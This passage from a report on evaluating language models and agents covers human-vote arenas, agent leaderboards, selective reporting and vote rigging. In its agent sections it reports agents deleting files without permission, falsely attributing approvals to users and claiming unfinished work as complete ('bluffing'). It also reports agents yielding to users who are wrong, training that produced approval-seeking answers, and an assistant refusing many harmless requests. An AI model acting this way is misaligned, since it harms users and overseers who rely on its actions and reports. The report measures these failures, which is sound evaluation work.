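Answer formats caused other mismatches. GPQA Diamond requires a last line such as "Answer: C". The Step-trained assistant left it out of 1,504 of 1,584 answers and scored 2.3%, while guessing among four options would give about 25%. The score therefore measures how well the assistant followed the format rather than its knowledge of science. The format matters when a program has to read the answer, but a voter wouldn't care about the missing line.

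Earlier studies also found that agreement between human votes and benchmark scores depends on the task. In *Estonian Native Large Language Model Benchmark* (2025), annotators compared Estonian answers without seeing the models' names. Their votes correlated at 0.86 with the models' exam scores but only 0.44 with automatic scores for news summaries. For *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models* (2025), Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues paid 2,104 annotators to compare four Llama 2 chat models with a fixed version of GPT-3.5. Scores on most of 160 benchmarks correlated strongly with the annotators' preferences. But the four models came from one family and differed mainly in size, so almost any two measures that improve with size would have agreed.

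### Training on the votes

In the second stage, from 10 to 13 October, each trainer received its own assistant's accepted battles, which numbered between 213 and 276. The records contained the questions, both answers and the vote, but not the opponent's name. The trainers had three more days, 500 GPU-hours and $150 each. Nobody told them about the pattern with length.

The trainers used the battles in different ways. Four, including Grok 4.7 and Kimi K3, built pairs of better and worse answers and trained their assistants to prefer the better one. Another four, including DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, trained theirs to imitate the preferred answers. GPT-6 Astra wrote 76 corrected answers and trained its assistant on them. MiniMax M3.1 Flash didn't train on its battles and instead used its assistant's own answers to public questions.

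Some trainers relied heavily on the few votes they had. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash repeated the winning answers 60 times in its training data and also wrote a new system prompt. One trainer concluded that length was "the only lever" on votes and encouraged longer answers. Another used a reward model to choose between versions. By the trainer's own measurement, that model matched the votes about as well as answer length did.

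The trainers' own tests predicted voters' preferences poorly. MiMo-V2.6-Pro had an LLM judge compare its new assistant with the previous version on 34 held-out battles, and the new version won five, lost one and tied 28. Kimi K3 had its assistant's lost battles judged again and found eight wins and four losses. With real voters, these were the only two assistants that fell further behind the reference after style control.

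### Did eight of the ten improve?

The researchers opened a second battle site for the new versions, and NVIDIA Instruct was the only model on both sites. They compared each assistant's gap to NVIDIA Instruct on one site with its gap on the other. The table gives the gaps with and without style control, and the change in benchmark progress.

| Trainer | Median answer, tokens | Gap with style control | Gap without style control | Benchmark change |
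|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 519 → 305 | +1 → +7 | −21 → −93 | +11 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 342 → 460 | −92 → −24 | −199 → −102 | −18 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 61 → 508 | −207 → −35 | −386 → −81 | +4 |
| Grok 4.7 | 454 → 401 | −56 → −46 | −139 → −132 | −1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 523 → 414 | −70 → −61 | −118 → −133 | −2 |
| Step 5 Preview | 326 → 322 | −160 → −62 | −246 → −155 | +1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 358 → 382 | −113 → −68 | −215 → −167 | +3 |
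| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 335 → 322 | −69 → −83 | −190 → −191 | +4 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 269 → 375 | −156 → −96 | −269 → −214 | +3 |
| Kimi K3 | 394 → 468 | −112 → −125 | −220 → −205 | 0 |

With style control, eight of the ten assistants did better against the reference in the second arena than in the first, with a median gain of 28 points. Seven did better without style control. These results are weaker evidence of broad progress than ten independent results would be, because every gap subtracts the same reference score. If NVIDIA Instruct scored too high by chance in the first arena, all ten assistants would seem to catch up in the second.

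That shared error is easy to estimate. Ratings average 1,000 in each arena, so the fall in NVIDIA Instruct's rating from 1,094 to 1,054 determines the assistants' average gain. The 40-point fall has a margin of error of about 116 points, so the votes are compatible with a large average improvement or with none.

Only the DeepSeek-trained assistant shows a clear gain. It gained 172 points, with a margin of error of about 140, and its rating relative to the other assistants also rose well above its old interval. Its median answer length grew more than eightfold, while its benchmark progress rose by only 4 points. Most likely, its knowledge barely improved but it stopped answering in fragments. That is an improvement for users, although a system prompt could have achieved much of it. Style control can't establish how much of the gain came from length, because it also discounts useful words.

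Length doesn't explain every change. The Step-trained assistant gained 98 points with answers about as long as before. Some of its gain may be luck, because a low first score is partly due to bad luck that is unlikely to repeat. The three lowest-rated assistants in the first arena made three of the four largest gains.

The Astra-trained assistant shows how much the choice of rating matters. It stayed level with NVIDIA Instruct when the rating controlled for style, but without that control it fell from 21 points behind to 93 points behind as its answers became shorter. A company that wants concise answers might count this as success, but relative to NVIDIA Instruct, voters liked the new version less than the old one.

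Even if the improvement were certain, it wouldn't show that the votes caused it. The trainers also had three more days of computing, and no group had the extra time without the feedback. The closest case is MiniMax M3.1 Flash, whose assistant gained 68 points, the third-largest gain, without any training on its battles. The voters and questions also changed between the two arenas. The first arena's voters included conference visitors, and the second arena's questions were different enough to change the length of NVIDIA Instruct's answers. Huang, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the feedback.

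Two additions would have helped and would have taken little extra effort. Putting the old assistants in the second arena would have let the same voters compare the old and new versions directly. Giving each trainer a second run without the battles would have shown how much of a difference three extra days make on their own.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a controlled test at Meta. Users of Meta's chatbot can mark an answer with a heart, which they do for about 0.1% of messages. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these hearts, then trained three versions of a Llama model that differed only in how much weight the prediction had, and randomly assigned users to the versions. Compared with the version that ignored hearts, a small weight raised the share of messages with a heart by 9.7%, and a larger one by 28%.

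So training on approval wins more approval, but scores for helpfulness and safety fell in both versions trained to get hearts. When pushed too far, the training produced answers ending with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Hearts are a cruder signal than a comparison of two answers, but RSI Arena's trainers also found a feature that voters reward and produced more of it.

Benchmark scores changed little in RSI Arena's second stage, with a median gain of 2 points. Changes in benchmark progress correlated at −0.19 with changes in the gap to the reference, and the researchers call the two unrelated. With only ten assistants, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.5, so it would be more accurate to say they found no sign of a link. The correlation between overall progress and adjusted ratings fell from 0.72 to 0.30, but with so few assistants, that could also be chance.

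Formatting also accounted for part of the benchmark change. The MiniMax-trained assistant lost 18 points of progress, mostly because its answers no longer ended in the format the scoring programs read. On GPQA Diamond, it left out the answer line 1,435 times, compared with 80 before, and its score fell from 48.3% to 4.7%.

### The targeted round

The order at the top was still unsettled when the second arena closed, so the organisers ran another round lasting a few hours with the three models that led without style control: NVIDIA Instruct and the DeepSeek- and Astra-trained assistants. This round produced 121 accepted votes.

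NVIDIA Instruct won 39 of its 65 battles against the Astra-trained assistant and lost 18, with eight undecided. It also beat the DeepSeek-trained assistant 17 to 6, and the DeepSeek-trained assistant beat the Astra-trained one 18 to 10.

The first of these results is the study's best direct evidence on whether the top assistant had caught up with NVIDIA's. NVIDIA Instruct won 68% of the decisive votes, with an interval of 56% to 80%. Two equally good models would produce a split this uneven less than 1% of the time. The ratings without style control predict 63%, which is within the interval, while those with style control predict 49%, which is below it.

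This doesn't contradict the adjusted ratings, which predict votes on answers of the same length and formatting. The two assistants are "level" only in that sense. Their real answers differed in both length and formatting, and people who used them preferred NVIDIA's by about two to one.

The round also has weaknesses. The organisers chose the three models after seeing the scores, and only 57 votes were decisive. The round is not a fully independent check on the ratings, because they include its 80 votes from battles without web search.

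### Votes and safety tests

The battles showed very little about safety. The Grok-trained assistant came second of the ten in the first arena with style control. On StrongREJECT, a benchmark of 313 harmful requests that measures how much useful help a model gives, it scored 34.4 out of 100, against 1.0 for NVIDIA Instruct and 1.2 for the Astra-trained assistant. It refused 63% of the requests, and NVIDIA Instruct refused 99%. Conference visitors testing a chatbot probably rarely ask for help with a crime, so most voters would never have seen the difference.

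Two more assistants gave more harmful help than the base model, which scored 16.9. The answers the base model gave were seldom coherent enough to be useful, so its low score doesn't show that it was cautious. The Step-trained assistant had the lowest risk on FORTRESS, another test of dangerous requests, but it refused 22.8% of harmless requests, compared with 2.4% for NVIDIA Instruct.

In the second stage, the MiniMax-trained assistant's StrongREJECT score rose from 2.6 to 24.5 while its rating from voters rose 68 points. Its trainer was the only one that didn't use its assistant's battles for training, so the cause of the higher StrongREJECT score must lie elsewhere in the new training. The DeepSeek-trained assistant, whose trainer relied heavily on winning answers, improved from 12.2 to 1.2. The experiment therefore shows that an assistant can become much more compliant with harmful requests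 while its rating rises, but it gives no good evidence that training on votes makes an assistant more harmful.

A single safety score could also have misled the researchers. The MiniMax-trained assistant hardly changed on FORTRESS (43.0 to 43.4) but became more honest on MASK (63.0 to 79.3), which tests whether a model lies under pressure. The MiMo-trained assistant improved slightly on StrongREJECT but fell from 84.7 to 56.5 on BBQ, a test of social bias, where it more often named a person when the question gave no basis for choosing one.

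Schaeffer and colleagues found that, on safety questions and prompts meant to provoke harmful or dishonest answers, people tended to prefer the older Llama 2 models that scored lower on most capability benchmarks. More capable models may have been easier to provoke into such answers, but four models are too few to tell.

A team that retrains its assistant should therefore rerun several safety tests on each new version, whether or not the training used votes. If MiniMax's trainer had checked only the battles, it would have seen a 68-point gain and no reason to hold back the new version.

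## Testing agents that do multi-step work

The assistants in RSI Arena wrote answers that a voter could read in a minute or two, but many agents now do tasks with many steps. Suppose a shop owner gives an agent a folder of 400 invoices and asks it to enter them in a spreadsheet, correct any errors and email the totals to an accountant. The agent might open hundreds of files, run dozens of commands and work for an hour before it reports back.

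### Why one vote covers too little

The owner can compare two finished spreadsheets but can't realistically check how each agent made them. In Arena's Agent Mode, which gives a model tools such as web search and a command line, sessions averaged about 16.5 tool calls, and about 8% ended with at least a million tokens of input in the final turn (Arena, June 2026). A million tokens of ordinary English would be about 750,000 words, or 50 hours of reading.

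A battle also needs two runs of every job. According to Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), the median coding task on 22 November cost $33.11 and took an hour with Claude Fable 5.2 on its "Max" setting. With Gemini 4 Carbon on "High", it cost $2.17 and took 17 minutes. At those medians, a battle between them would cost about $35, and 600 battles would cost about $21,000. The user would wait an hour for each battle even if both agents ran at once.

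Agents' actions have side effects that a vote can't undo. If both agents email totals to the accountant, the accountant gets two sets. A team can run each agent in its own sandbox, an isolated computer environment, so that neither overwrites the other's files. Without a sandbox, an agent can do damage quickly. TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* covers an allegation that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds.

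Later turns also depend on earlier ones. If one agent misreads the dates and the other leaves out the tax, the owner's correction to the first doesn't apply to the second. The owner then has to manage two separate conversations or abandon one. Judging only the first result would miss much of the work, because Arena found that people usually hand over a whole job at the start and then take back control after seeing the first response.

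### Two attempts to keep the battle

*BrowserArena* (Anupam, Brown and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that use websites. Paid participants wrote tasks that required clicking through real sites, such as comparing bus fares from several sellers. Two models drawn at random from a set of five then did each task with the same browser software. The participant saw both final answers and an animation of each agent's steps, marked individual steps as right or wrong, and voted for one agent or a tie.

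A typical response took about 35 minutes, and the researchers kept only 109 of 213 battles because of outages, logging problems and invalid entries. DeepSeek-R1 came first, although it was the only model that couldn't process screenshots. The order of the five models is uncertain because each took part in only about 44 battles on average. With that many battles, a model that won half of them would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points.

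New annotators judged 25 of the tasks again, taking 57 seconds on average. Their majority verdict matched the original vote on 63.2% of tasks, and pairs of annotators agreed 57.6% of the time. When Anupam and colleagues removed ties, these figures rose to 100% and 83%, so much of the disagreement was about when to call a tie rather than which agent was better. But even 25 matches out of 25 would be compatible with a true disagreement rate of about 11%.

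Multi-step work probably makes ties harder to judge. When both agents fail, some people may vote for the one that got further, while others call a tie. BrowserArena did not count votes of "both are bad", in order to measure partial progress. A test could reduce the disagreement between voters by asking separately whether each agent finished the task.

The researchers also tried two LLM judges on the same 25 tasks. GPT-4o matched 68% of the original votes and o4-mini 58%, with ties included. The new annotators' 63.2% falls between the two, so this comparison is too small to show that people judge such work more reliably. The participants' notes on individual steps were more informative than either kind of verdict. From these notes, the researchers identified recurring problems with pop-up banners and captchas, the puzzles websites use to block automated visitors.

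*CoArena* proposes a similar battle for agents that operate a desktop computer. A user submits a task, and two agents start it at the same time in separate, new sandboxes. Both agents get the same instructions, attachments, tools and limits on steps and time. A judge watches replays of both runs and sees both results, without knowing which agent produced which. The judge then picks a winner, calls a tie, marks both as unacceptable or declines to judge. A random share of battles goes to three judges to measure how well they agree.

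This design makes the comparison fair, but it doesn't prevent every side effect. The sandboxes can still reach public websites, so if both agents submit a booking form, they could make two bookings. The rules also exclude battles in which one agent produced no recorded actions, on the assumption that an outage was to blame. Excluding them can make an unreliable agent look better than it is.

The person who submitted the task may vote, but their vote counts only if nobody else judges the battle, because independent judges have less reason to favour a particular outcome. But for private work, such as preparing someone's accounts or planning their holiday, the submitter's vote should usually decide.

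No measured results yet show how well the method in *CoArena* works. The paper's main example uses 211 invented votes among five agents. It puts the leader at 1,140 points (interval 1,073 to 1,206) and the next agent at 1,050 (988 to 1,111). If only three people had cast all 211 votes, that would be too few people for the method to publish intervals. *CoArena* calculates that 100 battles between two equal agents would leave a margin of about 68 points either way. At $35 each, the battles would cost about $3,500 before paying any judges.

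### One agent per session

Agent Arena, the leaderboard for longer tasks that Arena opened in June 2026, assigns each session to one randomly chosen model instead of running a battle. Arena calculates the model's score from what happens in the session. The user doesn't learn which model did the work, even after giving feedback. This is close to an A/B test with dozens of versions, but limited to single sessions.

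Arena calls the method causal tracing. It treats an agent as a set of components, such as the tools, the system prompt and the orchestrator, the main model that decides which tools to call. If a program draws each component independently and at random, the same sessions can be used to estimate the effect of every component. The first leaderboard varied only the orchestrator. For each outcome, the formula in words is:

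effect of a model = average outcome with that model − average outcome expected from the baseline mix

The baseline is normally an equal mix of all the models. Suppose three models complete 80%, 70% and 60% of their tasks. The baseline is 70%, so their effects are +10, 0 and −10 percentage points. If a fourth model joins and completes 90%, the baseline rises to 75% and the first three models' effects fall to +5, −5 and −15, even though their completion rates haven't changed.

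A single reference model avoids this problem. The team can still compare a candidate with its reference on such a leaderboard by subtracting the reference's effect from the candidate's. The baseline cancels out, so the first model leads the second by 10 points both before and after the fourth joins. In autumn figures from Arena's *Net Improvement x Cost/task from real Agent Mode tasks*, Claude Opus 5.5 (Max) was at +20.35% and GPT-6 Astra (Max) at +15.15%. The 5.2-point difference is easier to interpret than either figure alone.

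With enough sessions, random assignment spreads easy jobs, hard jobs and strict users fairly evenly among the models. It can't do this for models that served at different times. Chen and colleagues found that users' standards rose month by month in the battle votes they studied, so a model tested mostly in June may have had more lenient users than one tested in November. Arena gives recent sessions more weight to keep up with such changes. The safest comparison uses only sessions from dates when both models were available.

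The method needs a lot of traffic because the two agents do different jobs, so chance differences in job difficulty no longer cancel out. To detect a rise in task completion from 70% to 75% with 80% power, a team would need about 1,250 rated sessions with each agent. With 3,000 sessions divided among five candidates and a reference, the smallest rise it could detect would be from 70% to about 78%. Arena has far more data, with 1,793,983 sessions across 49 models listed on 13 August (Arena, 2026), an average of about 36,600 per model.

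Switching models can also upset the random assignment. Agent Mode may switch to another model if a response is likely to fail and break the session, according to a help page that Arena (2026) updated on 18 November. This helps the user, but crediting the rescued job to the new model would make the failed model look better than it is. A team should count the session against the model originally assigned and report how often switches occurred.

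### The first five signals

Arena initially scored each model on five signals, calculated the effects separately and averaged them.

| Signal in June 2026 | What decided the outcome |
|---|---|
| Confirmed success | The user's last click on "approve" or "disapprove" for the task |
| Praise versus complaint | Success if the user's explicit praise outnumbered explicit complaints |
| Steerability | After the user corrected the agent, whether the user accepted the fix |
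| Bash recovery | How many more commands the agent needed after its own mistake made one fail, with a penalty for giving up |
| Tool hallucination | Failure if the agent called a tool that doesn't exist |

Bash is the language an agent uses to type commands to the computer. The last two signals come from the record of the agent's actions, while the other three depend on what the user notices. A shop owner who believes the totals are right will click "approve" and perhaps write "perfect, thanks", even if the totals are wrong.

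Missing feedback can also bias the scores. A user who gives up on an agent may close the page without clicking either button. If frustrated users do this more often than satisfied ones, a poor agent's score will be too high. Random assignment doesn't prevent this, because users decide whether to click after seeing the agent's work.

An agent can also score well on steerability by giving in to a user who is wrong. Arena found that agents that push back against a user usually sound firm but rarely stick to their position. If the owner wrongly insists that an invoice is from 2025 and the agent changes the correct date, the owner will accept the change.

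### Correcting the signals

Within about four months, Arena had found serious faults in two of the five signals. The old steerability score counted only what happened after a correction. An agent that made a mistake in 10 of 100 tasks and fixed six when the user pointed them out would score 60%. An agent that made a mistake in 40 of 100 tasks and fixed 32 would score 80%, even though it left eight mistakes unfixed instead of four and made its users write four times as many corrections.

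On 30 September, Arena changed the score to cover every turn it can judge, so getting something right the first time now counts. Repeated corrections also lower the score more than a single correction that the agent acts on immediately. The newest models need correcting less often than others but had received no credit for it, so the change was overdue for comparing them.

Bash recovery had the same fault. It covered only sessions in which a command had failed, so an agent that never made a mistake got no credit. The score also counted any successful command after a failure as a recovery, even if it was unrelated to the original problem. The rules for detecting failures were unreliable too, as they sometimes flagged a search that correctly found nothing, and missed errors in chained commands.

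On 12 October, Arena replaced this signal with bash reliability, the number of failures per command, and many models' scores shifted. An LLM judge now considers what each command was for, what happened, and whether the agent caused any error and fixed it within the same command. The new measure has its own weaknesses. An agent with two failures in 20 commands can lower its failure rate from 10% to 2% by running 80 more trivial commands that work. Someone also has to check the judge's verdicts against a sample of real logs, for the same reasons as with LLM judges of answers.

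Both old scores undermined the random comparison by counting only sessions in which something went wrong. Random assignment makes the models' sessions comparable at the start, but each model then runs into trouble in a different subset of them. A careful agent may fail only on the hardest jobs, which would make its failures harder to recover from. A team that designs its own signals should therefore calculate them over all the sessions it assigned, including the uneventful ones.

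By 18 November the leaderboard had become the Agent Arena Index, an equally weighted average of four signals. Confirmed success was now called task completion, and tool hallucination was no longer included. The Arena help page from that day describes bash reliability as failures per command in one place and as the number of retries after a failure in another. Scores from different months are comparable only if they use the same definitions, and Arena has promised to publish past scores recalculated under the new steerability and bash rules.

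The choice of signals can also decide which model looks best. On 22 November, Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) led the Coding Index by 107 points but was 8 points behind Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Max) on task completion, so its overall lead must come from the other signals. A company that cares mainly about finished tasks might prefer Sonnet, which Arena lists at $8.38 per task, about a quarter of Fable's cost. The points resemble battle ratings, but nobody voted between the two models, so the 107-point lead shouldn't be read as a win rate.

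### Failures that leave the user satisfied

Since 8 October, Arena has published a separate Alignment Index that counts three kinds of failure in real agent sessions. Arena's help page defines each kind. The last column shows how the shop owner could miss each one.

| Failure | What counts | Example with the invoices |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised action | The agent goes beyond the request or its permissions | It deletes invoices that it takes for duplicates, and the spreadsheet looks tidy |
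| False attribution | The agent attributes something to the user that the evidence contradicts | It records that the owner approved the deletion, in notes that the owner never opens |
| Deceptive completion | The agent claims to have finished a task that it hasn't | It reports checking all 400 totals after checking 40 |

In each case the owner may approve the work and praise the agent, which would raise its score on two of the four signals in the main index. A blind vote between two spreadsheets would have the same weakness, so a person or a program also has to check the log.

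Arena reports that GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the best of the 27 models in the index's 90,000 sessions, and that newer generations did better than older ones. Even the leading models deleted files without permission in some sessions. In a similar earlier finding, agents usually covered all parts of a multi-part request, but they sometimes left one unfinished and presented the job as complete, which Arena calls "bluffing".

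Models are hard to rank on rare failures, even with this much data. An average of about 3,300 sessions per model is plenty for comparing models on a failure that happens in one session in 20. But if a model deletes files without permission in one session in 1,000, 3,300 sessions would include about three such cases on average, and chance alone could produce anywhere from none to seven. As with other safety limits, a team worried about such an action should test for it directly.

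An agent may also report success because it missed the problem, so the count alone can't establish that it was "deceptive". Anupam and colleagues gave their five models 80 tasks on the BBC's website, where a privacy banner covered part of the page. DeepSeek-R1 never noticed the banner but marked tasks as complete more often than any other model. The researchers describe this as misleading users. However, R1 worked from a list of the page's elements rather than an image, so it may have found some answers without closing the banner. A reviewer has to check the result itself to tell whether a claim of success is true.

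### When to compare finished products

A battle is still the better test when people can judge the product without knowing how the agent made it. Pictures, slides and simple web pages suit this test, especially when taste matters and the agent needs no access to anything valuable. Arena still uses battles for this purpose, and since 26 October it has counted votes on pairs of images made during Agent Mode sessions towards its image rankings.

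Some companies use the same approach for code. Factory's *Agent Arena* (2025), which is separate from Arena's leaderboard of the same name, gives two coding agents an identical task and shows voters the results side by side. Factory's own agent, Droid, ranked first in December 2025, 29 points ahead of OpenAI's Codex. Automatic tests should come before voters' impressions, though, because an attractive web page can have a broken payment form.

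Battles also suit a team with little traffic, because both agents do the same job. With 200 jobs and 20% of votes undecided, a team could detect a true win rate of 61% with 80% power. If it randomly assigned each job to one of the two agents instead, task completion would have to rise from 70% to about 86% for the team to detect it. Win rate and task completion are different measures, but the figures show how much sensitivity a team loses when the agents do different jobs.

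The team can avoid most of the waiting and side effects by testing the agents on past jobs. For example, it could give each agent a copy of last year's invoices overnight, with email turned off, and show the owner both spreadsheets in the morning. Before the vote, a program can compare the totals with the accountant's final figures. Someone can then read the logs of a random sample of runs and look for deleted files and checks that never happened.

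A replay of this kind can't show how an agent responds when the owner changes the request halfway through, because the two runs would then need different replies. To test this, the team should randomly assign one agent to each live session, starting with jobs whose actions are all reversible.

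## Selective reporting and vote manipulation

Suppose the team tests ten versions of agent A's system prompt against the reference, and all ten are equally good. With about 540 decisive votes per version, each score has a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of 15 rating points. The highest of ten such scores is on average 1.54 standard errors too high, so the winning version will appear about 23 points better than it is. If the agent were level with the reference, publishing only that score would suggest a win rate of 53% instead of 50%.

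This inflation grows slowly with the number of versions and shrinks as each version gets more votes.

| Equally good versions tested | Average inflation, 540 votes each | Average inflation, 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 points | 4 points |
| 5 | 17 points | 7 points |
| 10 | 23 points | 10 points |
| 20 | 28 points | 12 points |
| 50 | 34 points | 14 points |

A fresh round of votes, cast after the team has chosen its version, removes the error because the luck that helped that version win the first round gives it no advantage in the second. This works only if the team reports the second score on its own. If it pools two rounds of equal size, about half of the 23-point error remains. Even with nine times as many new votes as old ones, about 2 points remain.

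In practice the versions will also differ in quality. If their true scores had a standard deviation of 15 points too, the winner would appear about 33 points better than the average version, and about half of that lead would be real. Choosing the best version is sensible, but the votes used to choose it can't also give a fair estimate of its score.

### What *The Leaderboard Illusion* found

Developers can do the same on a public leaderboard by testing several unreleased models and publishing only the best score. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) investigated this on Chatbot Arena in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. Several of them worked at Cohere, which enters its own models there. Their data covered 2 million battles from January 2024 to April 2025, with 243 models from 42 developers.

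"The Leaderboard Illusion" looked for unreleased models in about 5,800 random battles collected from Chatbot Arena in early 2025. It counted 27 private variants from Meta, in the run-up to the Llama 4 release, and 10 from Google. Meta had another 16 on the leaderboard for models that handle images. The start-up Reka had one, and academic laboratories had none.

Singh and colleagues also entered the same Cohere model twice under different names. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. Arena objected that the two confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is true, but a developer can exploit this noise by publishing only the higher score, which in this case was about 8 points above the average of the two. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,097 and 1,059. That 38-point gap slightly exceeds its margin of error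 of about 34 points, so part of it is probably real.

The study found large differences in how often models appeared. On some days, a single model from Google or OpenAI was in up to 34% of battles, while the highest share for a Reka model was 3.3%. More battles bring more votes, and a developer that serves its own model also receives the users' requests. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together accounted for 29.7% and 41 fully open-source models for another 8.9%.

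Arena replied that open models had 40.9% of the data and that the critics had left out open-weight models. In the revised paper, the two open groups add up to 38.6%, so both sides nearly agree on the total. They still disagree about whether the division is fair, and Arena defends showing the best models more often, regardless of who made them.

Arena had officially retired 47 models, but Singh and colleagues counted 205 that had almost stopped appearing. These included 88% of open-weight models, 89% of fully open-source ones and 80% of proprietary ones. If users' requests change after a model leaves, its score reflects only the older requests. In a simulation with four invented models, retiring one halfway through changed the final order. Because the researchers chose the win rates, the simulation shows that removals can distort a ranking, but it doesn't measure how much they distorted Arena's.

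### Does training on Arena data help?

Singh and colleagues tested whether access to Arena data matters by training three versions of a small Cohere model, with Arena battles making up 0%, 30% and 70% of the training data. On Arena-Hard, the win rates against Llama 3.1 8B were 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9%. The scores on the MMLU exam questions were 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, so the Arena data did not improve the model's general knowledge.

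The paper describes the rise from 23.5% to 49.9% as a gain of 112%, which is correct as a relative increase but sounds larger than 26 percentage points. As Arena pointed out, a gain on Arena-Hard is not the same as a gain on the live site. The experiment also included no model trained on the same amount of real conversation from another source, so any realistic chat data might have helped as much.

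Users repeat themselves, which is a more direct reason to expect some advantage on the live site. Of the requests that Cohere received from Arena in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word among those it received in January 2025. A developer with many of last month's requests has therefore already seen some of this month's.

### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 on 5 April 2025. In a post that Willison (2025) quotes, its head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, advertised a score of 1,417 on LMArena for "an experimental chat version" of Maverick. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion*, that score put it in second place. The downloadable model was a different version.

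Three days later LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles. The model's answers in them were long and heavily formatted, with many emoticons, as The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported. In a statement that Willison also quotes, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Meta had a partial defence, because the rules did not specifically forbid customised versions and it had labelled the model "Experimental", as heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes.

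LMArena then tested the downloadable version. It ranked below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, most of which had been out for some time, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

Testing 27 variants may have raised the 1,417 score somewhat by luck, but luck can't explain such a large fall. Voters probably did like the experimental version that much, and new votes on it would have given a similar score. But developers who downloaded Maverick got a different model. Only a rule that the tested and released versions must match can prevent this.

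### Arena's reply and its current rules

Arena also disputed the size of the inflation. Singh and colleagues had simulated private testing and reported a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants in one part of their paper, and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena objected that the simulation drew scores from a bell curve whose width the researchers had simply chosen, and that it mixed luck with real differences between variants. Arena's own simulation, based on its real votes, gave an inflation of about 11 points for 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each.

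Arena's figure is close to the 14 points in the table above, so it is a more believable estimate of the effect of luck alone. But Arena can publish a score after only 1,000 votes. With that few votes, the best of ten equally good variants would score about 17 points too high, which is more than twice the gap between the top two models on the text leaderboard in November 2026.

Under the policy of 30 April 2026, any developer may still test several unreleased variants, within the limits of Arena's system. If it then releases one, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough fresh votes arrive. In 2025 Arena had promised this label only when a developer tested more than ten variants in parallel, and would have removed it after 2,000 fresh votes. The newer rule covers every model tested this way but doesn't specify how many fresh votes are needed or whether the earlier votes still count.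 If they do, some of the inflation would remain.

Developers can also make a model available on Arena shortly before its general release. They must confirm in writing that it is identical to the version they will release, and release it within two weeks of the score. If the two versions differ, as Maverick's did before this rule existed, Arena takes the model off the leaderboard until it can test the public one.

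*The Leaderboard Illusion* made five recommendations, and the policy adopts only some of them.

| Recommendation | Arena's policy in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every variant tested | Not adopted. Developers receive the results privately and may withdraw a variant |
| Set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time | Not adopted. The only limit is Arena's capacity |
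| Retire equal shares of open and proprietary models | Not adopted. Arena gives examples of reasons for retiring a model but sets no shares |
| Choose pairs to reduce uncertainty in the ranking | Partly adopted. Public models usually have equal chances, with extra battles for new or leading ones |
| List every retired model | Adopted |

Fresh votes also don't correct for unequal access to data. Arena shares conversations from private tests with the developers, so those who test more variants get more data. A developer can use this data to learn what Arena's voters like, and fresh votes won't remove the resulting gain. Arena considers helping developers find their best model part of the purpose of a good benchmark. That is reasonable if the goal is to please its voters, but the winning variant may not be the most accurate one.

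Publishing every variant would not end the problem either, because a developer can release several near-identical models and advertise the one that scores highest by chance. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that this can benefit the developer even when every voter is honest. The paper proposes asking each developer to rank its own models beforehand. If the votes put a lower-ranked model above a higher-ranked one, both get the lower of the two scores. A developer's best score can then never exceed that of the model it ranked first, so extra copies bring almost no benefit. Arena's policy does not include this rule.

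### How many dishonest votes change a ranking?

Selective reporting uses honest votes, but someone could also cast dishonest ones to promote a model or push down a rival. Hiding the models' names makes this harder but doesn't prevent it. Researchers have measured the risk on copies of old Arena data, not on the live site.

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) used about 1.7 million votes to study how dishonest votes change a ranking. Near the top, fewer than 1,000 dishonest votes moved a model by one place, and about 3,100 lifted the fifth model to first. Models near the bottom had fewer votes and were easier to move. In January 2025, Chatbot Arena's developers knew of no real attempts at such manipulation. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) used a similar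 set of votes. Under conditions that favoured the manipulator, 20,000 dishonest votes raised models by about ten places on average.

Leaderboards with fewer votes are easier to manipulate. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) reported in *Leaderboard Hacking* that the number of dishonest votes needed grows roughly in proportion to the total. In a dataset of 100,000 votes, a gain of two or three places took up to 2,000 dishonest votes. At that rate, the same gain on Arena's main text leaderboard, which has 9.2 million votes, might take up to about 180,000.

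Fleisig and colleagues also found that models just below a group with similar scores were the easiest to move, which helps explain why the studies' figures differ so much. Close rankings are fragile even without manipulation, since Huang, Shen and colleagues changed the leader by removing just two votes.

### How well do the defences work?

Besides filtering votes as Arena does, a site can make each dishonest vote more expensive, for example by requiring a login, limiting votes per account or adding a test that bots struggle to pass. Huang, Nasr and colleagues estimated that attacking an undefended site would cost about $440. If the site counted only votes on prompts nobody had used before, each attempt would cost about $2.20. In their simulation, moving the fifth-ranked model to first took 206,000 attempts because that model rarely appeared, which would raise the total to about $450,000.

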